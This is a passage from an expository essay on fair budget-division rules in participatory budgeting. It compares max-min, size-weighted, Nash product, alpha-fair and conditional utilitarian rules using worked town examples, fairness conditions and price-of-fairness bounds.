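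Max-min fails all four conditions, as Tang and colleagues note. In the original town, the park group has 60% of the voters, so each condition entitles its members to a satisfaction of 0.6, but they get 0.33. In a town where 99 people want a park and one wants a footpath, max-min splits the budget evenly. Unanimous fair share would require spending 99% on the park, which would cut the lowest satisfaction from 1/2 to 1/100.

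The shortfall can be larger when there are more projects. In the earlier town with 91 park supporters and nine people who each want something different, max-min gives the park supporters 0.10 instead of 0.91. Aziz and colleagues measure a rule's shortfall from average fair share as the factor by which everyone's satisfaction would have to be multiplied to reach it. For max-min, the worst-case factor grows in proportion to the number of projects. The Nash product rule meets average fair share exactly.

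Max-min can fail some of these conditions even when no two voters are alike. Aziz and colleagues use an example with four voters:

- Voter 1 approves only *a*.
- Voter 2 approves *a* and *b*.
- Voter 3 approves only *b*.
- Voter 4 approves only *c*.

Max-min gives each project a third of the budget, which gives the four voters satisfactions of 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The first three voters are three quarters of the electorate, but only two thirds of the budget goes to projects that any of them likes, so max-min violates group fair share. It also violates core fair share, because the three could divide their 75% of the budget equally between *a* and *b* and get satisfactions of 0.375, 0.75 and 0.375, which is better for all of them.

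This division satisfies both unanimous fair share and average fair share. Voters 1 and 2, for instance, are half the electorate, and their average satisfaction is exactly 1/2. The division is a counterexample to Tang and colleagues' claim that average fair share implies group fair share.

Another condition, participation, requires that nobody does better by staying at home. Max-min meets it, because if the division chosen without a voter gave her more than the one chosen with her, it would still be the better of the two once she was counted. Strict participation requires that voting makes a person strictly better off, unless she would be fully satisfied anyway. Max-min fails this condition. If 59 of the 60 park supporters stayed at home, the park would still get its third, so none of them has a reason to vote as long as one other supporter does. Aziz and colleagues worry that many people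 would feel disenfranchised and not vote, and that the result would then misrepresent what residents want. Also, if every park supporter relies on another to vote, the park gets nothing.

All of these conditions except plain participation assume that influence should add up across people. Someone who thinks the budget should go where the need is greatest, rather than where each voter would direct their share, can reject them. That is easy to do in the training example but harder when the money is the residents' own taxes and the vote is meant to find out what they want.

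### Weighting by size

An obvious repair is to expect more satisfaction for larger groups. If $w_g$ is group *g*'s share of the population, the weighted rule is

$$\max_p \min_g \frac{u_g(p)}{w_g}$$

In the original town, the weighted rule equalizes the park's share divided by 0.6, the library's divided by 0.3 and the clinic's divided by 0.1, so they receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the budget. The rule always meets unanimous fair share. If each group spent its own share of the budget on something it approves, every ratio would be at least 1. Because the rule maximizes the smallest ratio, that ratio must also be at least 1 under the rule.

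Dividing by weight has a precedent in the literature on private goods. *Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited* (2021) covers people with unequal entitlements, divides each person's utility by their weight before comparing them, and proposes a weighted form of leximin.

But the repair breaks down when groups share projects. With the school available, let *t* be the lowest ratio, and let *p*, *l*, *c* and *s* again be the shares of the park, library, clinic and school. The constraints are

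$$p \ge 0.6t, \qquad l + s \ge 0.3t, \qquad c + s \ge 0.1t$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $p + l + s \ge 0.9t$. These shares total at most 1, so *t* is at most 10/9. Reaching 10/9 requires giving 2/3 of the budget to the park and 1/3 to the library and school combined. Under leximin, that third goes to the school because the clinic group likes it too.

The library and clinic groups together have 40 members, so group fair share entitles them to at least 40% of the budget, but they get 33%. The 30 library supporters alone require a third of the budget to go to the school. That third already gives the 10 clinic supporters more than three times their share, so including them does not increase the school's funding. If all 40 listed only the school on their ballots, they would count as one group and get 40%.

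So under the weighted rule a bloc can gain by hiding its differences. The park supporters and their three items show how this compares with plain max-min. Each cell gives the percentages for the park items, the library and the clinic:

| How the 60 park supporters vote | Plain max-min | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| All approve all three items | 33 / 33 / 33 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| Each 20 approve a different pair | 43 / 29 / 29 | 43 / 43 / 14 |
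| Each 20 approve a different single item | 60 / 20 / 20 | 60 / 30 / 10 |

Weighting removes the gain from splitting into groups with nothing in common, but it penalises groups that overlap. In the second row, the library gets as much as the park items, even though it has half as many supporters.

Trivial differences in what people approve can do even more damage. Suppose all 60 approve a single park, but 15 of them also approve a fountain, another 15 a bandstand, and another 15 both, which makes four groups of 15. The fountain and the bandstand get nothing, because the same money spent on the park pleases more people. Each of the four groups has a weight of only 0.15, so the park gets 27%, the library 55% and the clinic 18%. Plain max-min would have given the park a third, so the majority does worse under the weighted rule than under the rule it was supposed to fix.

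It is also easy to apply the weights the wrong way round. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, write the max-min rule with each group's utility multiplied by its size:

$$\max_c \min_a \; u_a(c) \times b_a$$

Here *c* is a proposal, *a* is a group and $b_a$ is the group's size. In the town, the rule makes 0.6 times the park's share equal to 0.3 times the library's and 0.1 times the clinic's, so the park gets 11%, the library 22% and the clinic 67%. This happens because the formula takes the minimum of the groups' total satisfaction, and a small group needs much more satisfaction per person to reach the same total as a large one. Multiplying by size gives larger groups more influence in a utilitarian sum, but less when it is done before taking a minimum. It makes no difference when all the groups are the same size, as in the researchers' example of three groups of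 33 people.

A rule can also give partial weight to group size. In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) derive a family of bargaining solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to an exponent $\alpha \ge 0$. With these weights, the park, library and clinic in the original town each get a third of the budget when $\alpha$ is 0. They get 60%, 30% and 10% when $\alpha$ is 1, and 47%, 33% and 19% when $\alpha$ is 1/2. A council would still have to justify its choice of $\alpha$, and intermediate weights don't solve the problem of overlapping groups.

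### When equal weight per group makes sense

The answer depends partly on what the money buys. The budget model assumes that a park serves 60 people as well as 10. If crowding makes satisfaction depend on spending per user, even plain max-min gives larger groups more. In the original town, equal spending per user would give the groups 60%, 30% and 10% of the budget. Ignoring size is most plausible for things that cost about the same however many people use them, such as a news bulletin in a minority language. Aziz and colleagues count broadcasting among the cases where numbers should matter. That seems right for hours of entertainment, but less so for a basic news service.

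Equal weight also makes sense when the parties to an agreement are the groups themselves. In *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues study a solution that divides a fixed sum equally among coalitions, whatever their size. They accept that it produces the joint-bargaining paradox, but think this matters less when coalitions are fixed and members can't leave, as when countries negotiate cuts in greenhouse gases. Vidal-Puga makes the same point about tariff talks and the member states of a federation. Fixed membership keeps groups from splitting, but it doesn't by itself make equal weight fair, because equal weight gives a citizen of a small country more influence than a citizen of a large one. The case for equal weight is stronger if the agreement needs each country's consent.

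Faiths are a harder case because people can disagree about how many there are. Suppose a hospital has one prayer room and divides its hours among Christians, Muslims and Jews. Equal time is a reasonable way to let each faith hold its services, even if most patients are Christian. But if Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians each want separate services, counting them as three groups would give Christians 60% of the hours. Max-min doesn't determine which divisions deserve separate protection, so the hospital has to decide that before applying the rule.

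A charity that divides money among moral worldviews has some reason not to weight them by their number of followers, because how many people hold a view is weak evidence that it is right. Clone invariance is useful here because listing the same view twice doesn't change the result. But listing two versions of a view that favour different projects does change it, so whoever writes the list has a lot of power. If the charity thinks one view is much more likely to be right than another, equal weights don't reflect that judgement.

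There is little reason to give groups equal weight when they come from a town's approval ballots. These groups exist only because some people happened to tick the same boxes, and nobody negotiated on their behalf or agreed to be bound as a member. Residents vote as individuals, and they aren't treated as equals if the 60th park supporter has no influence while the one person who wants a skate ramp gets a quarter of the budget. The council might still want to guarantee the clinic enough money to open, but the reason would be its 10 patients' need, which would be just as great if they had ticked the same boxes as everyone else.

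## How much total satisfaction does max-min give up?

Without the school on the town's list, max-min reaches a total satisfaction of 33.3 out of a possible 60, giving up 44%. Adding the school raises the total to 50 and reduces the loss to 17%.

### What each step of protection costs

Suppose the council guarantees every group a satisfaction of at least *f* and then makes the total as high as it can. Without the school, the library and the clinic must each get *f*, which leaves 1 − 2*f* for the park. The best total is

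$$60(1-2f) + 30f + 10f = 60 - 80f$$

for any *f* up to 1/3. With the school, a single payment of *f* protects both of the smaller groups and leaves 1 − *f* for the park, so the best total is

$$60(1-f) + 40f = 60 - 20f$$

for any *f* up to 1/2.

| Guarantee to every group | Best total without the school | Best total with the school |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 0.1 | 52 | 58 |
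| 0.2 | 44 | 56 |
| 1/3 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| 1/2 | impossible | 50 |

Each unit of money moved from the park to another project lowers total satisfaction by the difference in their numbers of supporters. That difference is 30 for the library and 50 for the clinic, and the council has to move money to both. It is only 20 for the school, and moving money there protects both groups at once. Max-min therefore gives up less total satisfaction when the groups it protects like the same project, and less still when that project is nearly as popular as the favourite.

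Each point on these lines is the result of a rule that maximises the total above a guaranteed floor:

$$\max_p \sum_i u_i(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i(p) \ge f \;\text{ for every } i$$

Maximizing total satisfaction subject to a floor on each group's satisfaction applies the "restricted utility" from Rawls's debate to a budget, and it is still a linear program. A floor of zero gives the utilitarian rule. The highest possible floor gives a max-min division, except that total satisfaction settles ties instead of leximin. The Nash product division can have a lower total than this method gives for the same minimum satisfaction. This happens in the example without the school, where the Nash product gives the library 30% of the budget because it has 30 supporters, while a floor of 0.1 gives it only 10%.

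The line can also bend. Suppose 30 residents approve *a* and *b*, 20 approve *a* and *c*, and 10 approve *b* and *c*. Project *a* has the most supporters, so the utilitarian total is 50. The council can guarantee the last group up to 1/2 by moving money from *a* to *b*, which has 40 supporters, and this lowers the total by at most 5. Beyond that point, the second group falls short unless *c* gets money too, and *c* has only 30 supporters. Raising the floor from 1/2 to the max-min level of 2/3 lowers the total by another 5, so the total now falls three times as much for the same increase in the floor.

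Guaranteeing everyone at least half the max-min level never gives up more than half as much total satisfaction as full max-min does. This is because the council can average the utilitarian and max-min divisions, which gives everyone at least half the max-min level and a total halfway between the totals of the two divisions.

All these losses come from adding up satisfaction over people. If each group counts once instead, max-min gives up nothing in the town without the school, where every division has a group total of 1. With the school, the best group total is 2 − *f*, so max-min gives up a quarter of it. Adding the school therefore reduces the loss from max-min when we total satisfaction by person but increases it when we total by group.

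### One popular project and many small ones

The loss can be far larger than 44%, for example when 991 of 1,000 voters want only the first of 10 projects and the other nine voters each want a different one of the rest.

| Rule | Total satisfaction | Share of highest total | Lowest satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 991 | 100% | 0 |
| Nash product | 982 | 99% | 0.001 |
| Floor of 0.01 | 902 | 91% | 0.01 |
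| Floor of 0.05 | 545.5 | 55% | 0.05 |
| Max-min | 100 | 10% | 0.1 |

The Nash product rule keeps nearly all of the highest possible total satisfaction but gives nine people only a thousandth of the budget each. Raising their shares to a hundredth each lowers the total by about 8% of the highest possible. Max-min raises their shares to a tenth each, which lowers the total by a further 81% of the highest possible.

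Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (2020) prove in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice* that, with *m* projects, max-min always keeps at least 1/*m* of the highest possible total satisfaction. Max-min gives each of the *n* people at least 1/*m*, so its total is at least *n*/*m*, and no total can exceed *n*. The guarantee can't be better than 1/*m*, because in the pattern above, max-min's share falls towards 1/*m* as the popular project gains supporters.

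They mainly study the price of fairness, the worst-case loss in total satisfaction from requiring a division to be fair. Even the individual fair share, which seems modest, can greatly reduce the total. Suppose 10 voters want one project and 100 others each want a project of their own. Each of the 100 is entitled to 1/110 of the budget, which leaves 1/11 for the popular project. Total satisfaction is then about 1.8, whereas funding only the popular project would give 10. With $m$ projects, no rule that meets the individual fair share can guarantee more than $2/\sqrt{m}$ of the highest total.

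One might expect fairness to groups to cost even more. It doesn't, at least in the worst case. The Nash product rule meets all the group conditions from the previous section, and it always keeps at least

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{m}} - \frac{2}{m}$$

of the highest total. With 100 projects that is 18%, against 1% for max-min. The reason is that average fair share protects large groups as well as small ones. If the most popular project has $a_1$ supporters, their average satisfaction must be at least $a_1/n$, so together they have at least $a_1^2/n$. Set them aside, find the project with the most supporters among the remaining voters, and repeat. The total is at least

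$$\frac{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \dots + a_m^2}{n}$$

In the town without the school this is (3,600 + 900 + 100)/100 = 46, which is exactly the Nash product total.

The conditional utilitarian rule, which Conal Duddy proposed in 2015, has the same guarantee. It gives each voter 1/*n* of the budget and spends that share on whichever of her approved projects has the most supporters overall. Michorzewski and colleagues show that its total satisfaction is never below that of the Nash product rule. Maximizing total satisfaction while guaranteeing each voter at least 1/*n* does at least as well as the conditional utilitarian rule, because that rule's division also meets the 1/*n* floor.

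In an example with four voters, one approves *a* and *b*, one *a* and *c*, one *a* and *d*, and the fourth *b*, *c* and *d*. The conditional utilitarian rule gives *a* 75% of the budget, which achieves 92% of the highest possible total satisfaction and gives the fourth voter a satisfaction of 0.25. The Nash product rule gives *a* 62.5%, which achieves 88% of the highest total and gives the fourth voter 0.375. Max-min gives *a* 40%, which achieves 80% and gives the fourth voter 0.6. Under all three rules, total satisfaction is 3 − *f*, where *f* is the fourth voter's satisfaction, so raising *f* lowers the total by the same amount.

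Coordination matters for these guarantees. Spreading each voter's 1/*n* evenly over everything she approves lowers the worst-case share to the order of $1/m^{2/3}$. Funding projects in proportion to their approvals matches the Nash product guarantee but doesn't even meet the individual fair share.

### Limits that depend on the number of people

An older set of results counts people instead of projects and isn't restricted to approval ballots. In *The Price of Fairness* (2011), Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis assume that everyone's satisfaction can range from zero to the same maximum, and that the average of any two possible outcomes is also possible. The largest fraction of the total that max-min can then lose with *n* people is

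$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^2$$

For proportional fairness, which here means maximising the Nash product, their limit is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)^2$$

With nine people the limits are 64% and 44%, and with 100 people they are 96% and 81%.

The budget model can reach both. Suppose *k* of *n* residents want a park and each of the others wants a different project. Max-min splits the budget equally among *n* − *k* + 1 projects, so it keeps $n / (k(n-k+1))$ of the highest total. This share is smallest when just over half the residents want the park. With five park supporters out of nine, max-min gives a total of 1.8 out of a possible 5, a loss of 64%. The Nash product rule does worst when the group of park supporters is smaller. With three out of nine, it gives a total of 1.67 out of a possible 3.

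*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) tightens some of these limits. Two people who maximise the Nash product can lose at most 6.7% of the total, down from the 8.6% limit given by the 2011 formula. For two people using max-min, the limit is 11%.

The paper also covers people with different maximum satisfactions. Max-min then applies to the fraction of their own maximum that each person gets, while the total still adds up the raw amounts. Losses are largest when one person has a high maximum and everyone else has a very low one. Suppose one resident could reach 1 and another only 0.01, and they want different projects. Both rules split the budget in half, for a total of 0.505 out of a possible 1, a loss of almost 50%. This is Oscar's case after rescaling, so how much the loss matters depends on what his small numbers mean. With *n* people the loss stays below 1 − 1/*n*, because both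 rules give everyone at least 1/*n* of their maximum.

### What other rules cost the worst-off

Tang and colleagues study the reverse question of how much of the best possible minimum other rules secure. In the earlier town with 99 park supporters and one footpath supporter, the utilitarian rule leaves the footpath supporter with 0, so it guarantees none of the best minimum. Any rule that meets unanimous fair share gives her 0.01, which is 2% of the best minimum of 0.5. With *n* voters, one of whom supports the footpath, the fraction is 2/*n*, so no rule that meets unanimous fair share can guarantee more than that.

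The Nash product rule comes very close to this limit. Let $u_i$ be person *i*'s satisfaction under the Nash product rule and $v_i$ her satisfaction under any other division. A small step towards the other division can't raise the product, which means that

$$\sum_i \frac{v_i}{u_i} \le n$$

Now let the other division be max-min, with minimum *t*, and let *u* be the lowest satisfaction under the Nash product rule. The worst-off person's ratio is at least *t*/*u*. Everyone else's is at least *t*, because nobody's satisfaction exceeds 1. So

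$$\frac{t}{u} + (n-1)t \le n$$

When *t* is close to 1, this forces *u* to be high too. When *t* is low, the individual fair share of 1/*n* is a substantial part of *t*. Together, the two protections are weakest when *t* is just over 1/2, where they still guarantee $2/n - 1/n^2$ of the best minimum. With 100 voters this is 1.99%, compared with the limit of 2%.

Another rule, random priority, reaches 2/*n* exactly. It puts the voters in a random order, lets the first choose her favourite divisions, lets the second choose among those, and so on, then averages the results over all possible orders. If *t* is at most 1/2, the individual fair share is enough, because everyone comes first in 1/*n* of the orders. If *t* is higher, any two voters must have a project in common, so each voter has a satisfaction of 1 whenever she comes first or second.

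The conditional utilitarian rule is weaker here and can secure little more than 1/*n*. In an example with 100 voters, one project pleases everyone except voter 100. For each of the 4,851 pairs among the first 99 voters, another project pleases everyone except that pair. The first project has 99 supporters and the others have 98, so the rule gives the first project 99% of the budget. This keeps almost all of the possible total satisfaction but leaves voter 100 with 0.01. An even split over all the projects would give everyone at least 0.97 and lower the total by only about 1%. The Nash product rule would give voter 100 nearly 0.5.

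### Losses in simulations and real votes

Worst cases say little about what a council should expect. Michorzewski and colleagues simulated elections with three kinds of voters. In the spatial model, voters and projects are random points in a square and people approve the projects nearest to them. In the second model, voters approve projects at random. In the third, each voter's ballot is a noisy version of one of three rankings, as if the town had three camps. The table gives the average share of the highest total with 10 projects and 1,000 voters, followed by the lowest share in 500 elections:

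| Rule | Spatial | Random | Three camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional utilitarian | 92% (73%) | 99% (96%) | 97% (94%) |
| Nash product | 86% (67%) | 97% (91%) | 91% (86%) |
| Max-min | 72% (49%) | 97% (90%) | 82% (57%) |

Max-min loses between 3% and 28% of total satisfaction on average, well below the 90% it could lose with 10 projects. But these voters are easy to please because they approve about half the projects on average, while the worst cases all involve voters who want only one project.

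Even a few voters who each approve only one project can determine the max-min division. In the random model, more than 100 of the 1,000 voters approve only one project each, and almost certainly every project is some voter's only choice. Max-min must then give each project exactly a tenth of the budget, whatever the other voters want. The resulting total satisfaction, as a fraction of the highest possible total, equals the average number of supporters per project divided by the number of supporters of the most popular project. The loss is small in the random model because all projects have similar support. The same equal split could lose much more satisfaction in a city with thousands of voters and a few clear favourites.

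Most of the evidence from real votes is about proportional rules. The closest evidence for max-min comes from the simulated lottery for Californian classrooms, where the average loss was at most 2%. That result may not apply to parks, because classrooms are private goods.

*A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026) applies several proportional rules to more than 1,300 participatory budgeting elections in the Pabulib library, where each project is funded in full or not at all. It compares them with the greedy rule that cities commonly use, which funds projects in order of popularity and skips any that no longer fit the budget. The proportional rules kept between 78% and 94% of the greedy rule's total satisfaction. Under the greedy rule, about 20% of voters got none of the projects they had approved. The paper's new rules reduced this share to between 13% and 15% in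 elections with more than 30 projects, but raised it slightly, to 21% or 22%, in elections with 10 or fewer.

Proportional rules don't reliably protect small groups when projects are indivisible. In a school-building example from *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting* (2024), the utilitarian and proportional outcomes both neglect a small district, while the max-min outcome does not.

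The greedy rule is also an imperfect benchmark, because its own total can be far below the maximum. If 501 people want a $1,000 bench and 500 want a pool that costs the whole budget of $1 million, it buys the bench and can no longer afford the pool. Baychkov, Brill and Peters (2025), in *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares*, therefore express their guarantees in terms of project costs. The method in their title gives every voter an equal part of the budget and lets supporters pool their money to buy projects. If the budget is *b*, and the cheapest and the most expensive project cost $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$, it keeps at least

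$$2\sqrt{\frac{c_{\min}}{b}} - \frac{c_{\min} + c_{\max}}{b}$$

of the highest total. With a budget of $1 million and projects costing between $10,000 and $30,000, this is 16%. In the same setting the greedy rule is sure of 97%. No rule that meets a standard proportionality condition can guarantee much more than the formula, although the Pabulib results suggest that such rules usually do several times better in practice.

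Many cities instead protect small areas by giving each district its own budget. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, find that a city with a proportional rule can often do without these separate budgets, and that dropping them would raise voters' overall satisfaction. One possible reason, based on the trade-off lines, is that separate budgets make it harder for two districts to jointly fund a project both would use, and shared projects make it possible to protect small areas with little loss of total satisfaction.

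## Which rules lie between max-min and the utilitarian sum?

A guaranteed floor protects everyone up to a fixed level and treats all gains above that level alike. A council may instead want to favour the worse-off at every level, without giving them the absolute priority that max-min does.

### One number for inequality aversion

Prioritarians do this by maximising the sum of $f(u_i)$, where *f* gets flatter as satisfaction grows. In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson used a convenient family of such functions to measure income inequality. It has one parameter, α, for how strongly the council dislikes inequality:

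$$\max_p \sum_i \frac{u_i(p)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

Here α can be zero or any positive number, and $\log u_i$ replaces the fraction when α is 1. Setting α = 0 gives the utilitarian rule. Setting α = 1 gives the Nash product rule, because maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the utilities also maximizes their product.

A small gain for someone with satisfaction *u* counts in proportion to $1/u^{\alpha}$. In the town without the school, a little more money for a project with $n_g$ supporters and a share $p_g$ therefore adds value at a rate of $n_g / p_g^{\alpha}$. At the best division these rates are equal, so each project's share is proportional to

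$$n_g^{1/\alpha}$$

For α = 2, the shares are proportional to the square roots of 60, 30 and 10, which are about 7.7, 5.5 and 3.2.

| α | Park | Library | Clinic | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60 |
| 1/2 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 53 |
| 1 (Nash product) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46 |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 40 |
| 5 | 39% | 34% | 27% | 36 |
| Limit (max-min) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33 |

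The row for α = 2 matches the division that Chae and Moulin's group weights gave with an exponent of 1/2. They also call their exponent α, but it is the reciprocal of the α used here.

As α grows, the least satisfied people increasingly dominate the sum. With α = 20, one person with satisfaction 0.1 carries as much weight as about half a million people with satisfaction 0.2. In the limit, the rule becomes max-min, with ties broken by leximin.

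How large α must be to come close to max-min depends on the number of voters. When α is above 1, the rule minimises the sum of $1/u_i^{\alpha-1}$. If max-min guarantees everyone *t*, its division keeps this sum at or below $n/t^{\alpha-1}$. No single person's term can exceed the sum, so under the α rule everyone has at least

$$\frac{t}{n^{1/(\alpha-1)}}$$

With α = 11, the α-fair rule guarantees every voter at least 63% of the max-min level when there are 100 voters, but only 25% when there are a million. Under any finite α, a large enough group can outweigh a small one, so only max-min, the limit as α goes to infinity, is clone invariant.

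### How to choose α

The most direct way to choose α is to ask about trade-offs. Suppose one resident has a satisfaction of 0.2 and another has 0.4. How much may the better-off resident lose so that the other gains 0.01? Under the formula, the largest acceptable loss is $2^{\alpha}$ times the gain, so a limit of 0.01 means α = 0, 0.02 means α = 1 and 0.04 means α = 2. If a council would accept a loss of up to 0.10, its α is about 3.3.

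The formula then fixes the answer for every other pair of people. If a loss of 0.04 is acceptable when one person has twice as much as the other, a loss of 0.16 must be acceptable when she has four times as much. The formula also treats a pair at 0.2 and 0.4 the same as a pair at 0.01 and 0.02, because these rules' rankings stay the same when everyone's satisfaction is multiplied by the same number. No other rules of the form $\sum f(u_i)$ have this property. It is reasonable if only ratios matter, but less so if 0.2 is enough to keep a clinic open and 0.01 isn't. A council that thinks in such thresholds should probably use a floor.

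Someone behind Harsanyi's veil of ignorance could choose α by asking how much risk she would accept. Suppose she is equally likely to end up with 0.2 or 0.8. If the lowest certain value she would accept instead of this gamble is 0.5, her α is 0. A value of 0.4 corresponds to α = 1, 0.32 to α = 2, and 0.2 to max-min. Rawls's objection that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance applies to this method too, and different residents will give different answers.

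A council could also try several values of α and pick the division it likes. But if it has already seen the ballots, choosing α amounts to choosing the clinic's budget, and the formula only makes that choice look neutral. It would be better to fix α before the vote.

The value α = 1 has the best independent justification. Unanimous fair share requires that each group in the original town receive a share of the budget at least equal to its share of the population. Those shares add up to 1, so only the proportional division qualifies, and $n_g^{1/\alpha}$ is proportional to $n_g$ only when α is 1. Raising α above 1 moves money from large groups to small ones, and lowering it below 1 does the reverse. When α is below 1, the rule can even violate individual fair share. With α = 1/2, a lone footpath supporter in a town with 99 park supporters gets about 0.0001 of the budget rather than the 0.01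 she is entitled to.

When $\alpha$ is at least 1, the individual fair share always holds. Suppose the worst-off person has utility *u*. Moving money to a project she approves raises the total that the rule maximizes by at least $1/u^{\alpha}$ per unit, and taking that money proportionally from all current spending lowers it by at most $n/u^{\alpha-1}$ per unit. At the best division the gain can't exceed the loss, so *u* is at least 1/*n*.

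### The Nash product

The only value of α that doesn't require the council to measure every group's satisfaction in a common unit is α = 1. This rule is also efficient, because making someone better off and nobody worse off raises the product it maximizes.

Its protection of groups follows from the inequality that bounded its effect on the worst-off. If *u* lists people's satisfactions under the Nash product rule and *v* lists them under any other division, then

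$$\sum_i \frac{v_i}{u_i} \le n$$

Suppose all members of a group *S* approve the same project, and let *v* be the division that spends the whole budget on it. Each member then has $v_i = 1$, so the sum of $1/u_i$ over the group is at most *n*. The harmonic mean of the members' satisfactions is |*S*| divided by this sum, so it is at least |*S*|/*n*. Their average satisfaction is at least as large as the harmonic mean, so it is also at least |*S*|/*n*, as average fair share requires.

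The proof of core fair share is similar. Suppose *S* could take |*S*|/*n* of the budget and spend it so that no member loses and at least one gains. Let *v* be the result of spending the whole budget in the same proportions. Then $v_i/u_i$ is at least *n*/|*S*| for every member and higher for at least one, so the ratios add up to more than *n*, which is impossible.

Average fair share can be demanding enough to determine the whole division. Take Moulin's problem, in which voters 1 to 5 approve *d*; *c*, *d* and *e*; *a* and *b*; *a* and *c*; and *b*, *d* and *e*. Voters 3 and 4 share project *a*, so their satisfactions must add up to at least 2 × 2/5. Voters 1, 2 and 5 share *d*, so theirs must add up to at least 3 × 3/5. Writing each project's share as its letter,

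$$2a + b + c \ge 0.8, \qquad b + c + 3d + 2e \ge 1.8$$

The left-hand sides add up to 2 + *d*, because the five shares add up to 1. So *d* is at least 0.6, which leaves at most 0.4 for the other four shares. The first condition then requires all of that 0.4 to go to *a*. The Nash product rule gives this division.

The Nash product rule also satisfies decentralization. If a faction shares no projects with anyone else and receives a share *s*, each member's satisfaction is *s* times what it would be if the faction had the whole budget. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so disagreements inside the faction don't affect the best *s*. If the 60 park supporters disagree over a playground, tennis courts and a pond, those items still get 60% in total, and the library and the clinic still get 30% and 10%. Max-min gave the park items anything from 33% to 60%, depending on how the supporters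 voted.

Aziz and colleagues prove that the rule also meets strict participation. Roughly, a voter's ballot could leave her satisfaction unchanged only if the same division were best with and without it. Suppose that division funds both a project she approves and one she doesn't, and the other voters' ballots exactly balance the two. Adding her ballot then tips the balance towards the project she approves, so the division is no longer best.

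Finding the division is harder than under max-min. It can involve irrational numbers, so a computer can only approximate it, though to any desired precision. *Collective Choice from the Probability Simplex with Application to Donor Coordination* (Greger, 2025) also describes a way for people to reach it by themselves. Each person controls a part of the budget and repeatedly divides it among projects in proportion to the satisfaction she currently gets from each.

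In the town with the school, suppose all four projects start with 25% and everyone adjusts at the same time. The park group always puts its 60% into the park. Library supporters get as much from the library as from the school, so they split their money evenly between the two, and clinic supporters do the same with the clinic and the school. The school now has 20%, the library 15% and the clinic 5%. Library and clinic supporters now get more from the school than from their first choice, so they shift money towards it. The school's share rises to 25%, then 29%, and approaches the 40% that the Nash product rule gives it.

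The rule's main weakness is its treatment of very small groups. The lone footpath supporter in a town with 99 park supporters gets 1% of the budget, which may not pay for any footpath. With α = 2 she would get 9%, and total satisfaction would fall from 98 to 90. Max-min would give her 50% and reduce the total to 50. A council that wants to give her more than a proportional share but less than half has a reason to choose an α above 1. It then has to explain to the park supporters why each of them controls less than 1% of the budget.

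### Units that make the sum and max-min agree

The Nash product rule is more than a midpoint on a scale. Suppose the council has settled on a zero point for each person but not on units, and some division puts everyone above zero. There is then a choice of units for which the Nash product division maximises both the total and the minimum. The proof has four steps:

1. Find the Nash product division and call person *i*'s satisfaction under it $u_i$.
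2. Divide each person's satisfaction by her own $u_i$. This changes her unit but not her zero point. Under the Nash product division everyone now has exactly 1, so the total is *n*.
3. Under any other division, person *i* has $v_i/u_i$ in the new units. By the inequality above, these add up to at most *n*, so no division has a higher total.
4. If some division gave everyone more than 1, its total would exceed *n*. So no division has a higher minimum either. Nor can anyone rise above 1 unless somebody else falls below it, so leximin picks the same satisfaction levels.

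Step 3 assumes that the council can mix any two divisions, as it can with a divisible budget.

The converse is also true. Suppose that, in some units, a division gives everyone the same positive satisfaction and has the highest total. Scale the units so that everyone has 1. Under any other division the average is at most 1, and positive numbers with an average of at most 1 have a product of at most 1. So the original division has the highest product, and changing the units back doesn't affect that.

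The earlier town with a sports group and a theatre group shows how this works. In thousands of dollars, the hall was worth 100 to the sports group, the theatre was worth 40 to the theatre group, and the community centre was worth 60 and 30. Adding up dollars favours the hall, with a total of 100 against 90 for the centre. Max-min in dollars splits the budget between the centre and the theatre. The Nash product rule funds only the centre, so the new units are $60,000 for the sports group and $30,000 for the theatre group:

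| Project | Sports group | Theatre group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports hall | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Theatre | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Community centre | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The centre now has the highest total and the highest minimum.

In the original town, every full division of the budget gives the same total in the new units. Max-min then picks 60%, 30% and 10%, as it did when the council divided each group's satisfaction by its size. With the school on the list, dividing by size gave the 40 library and clinic supporters only a third of the budget. The new units account for the project both groups share, and so give them 40%.

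This result is a good argument for the Nash product when nobody has any basis for comparing the groups, since it offers one division that a utilitarian and an egalitarian could each accept on some scale. But that scale is derived from the division itself. In the original town, it makes a unit of satisfaction count six times as much for a clinic supporter as for a park supporter, and the only evidence for this is that the clinic got a sixth as much money. If the council has independent reasons to think that 0.1 units of satisfaction mean the same to both groups, the utilitarian and the egalitarian will disagree again. The result also takes the zero points as given, so it doesn't settle the disputes about fallbacks.

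### Letting each voter direct a slice

The conditional utilitarian rule spends each voter's 1/*n* share of the budget on the most popular project she approves, splitting it equally if several projects tie. The rule needs no optimisation, so a council could apply it by hand with a list of approval counts.

The rule can waste money because voters don't coordinate. In the five-voter problem, *d* has three supporters and every other project has two. Voters 1, 2 and 5 fund *d*. Voter 3 splits her fifth of the budget between *a* and *b*, and voter 4 splits his between *a* and *c*. So *b* and *c* each get 10%, the combination that was wasteful in Moulin's example. Moving that money to *a* and *d* would raise voter 1's satisfaction from 0.6 to 0.7 without lowering anyone else's.

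| Rule | Division | Satisfaction of voters 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | *d* 100% | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 |
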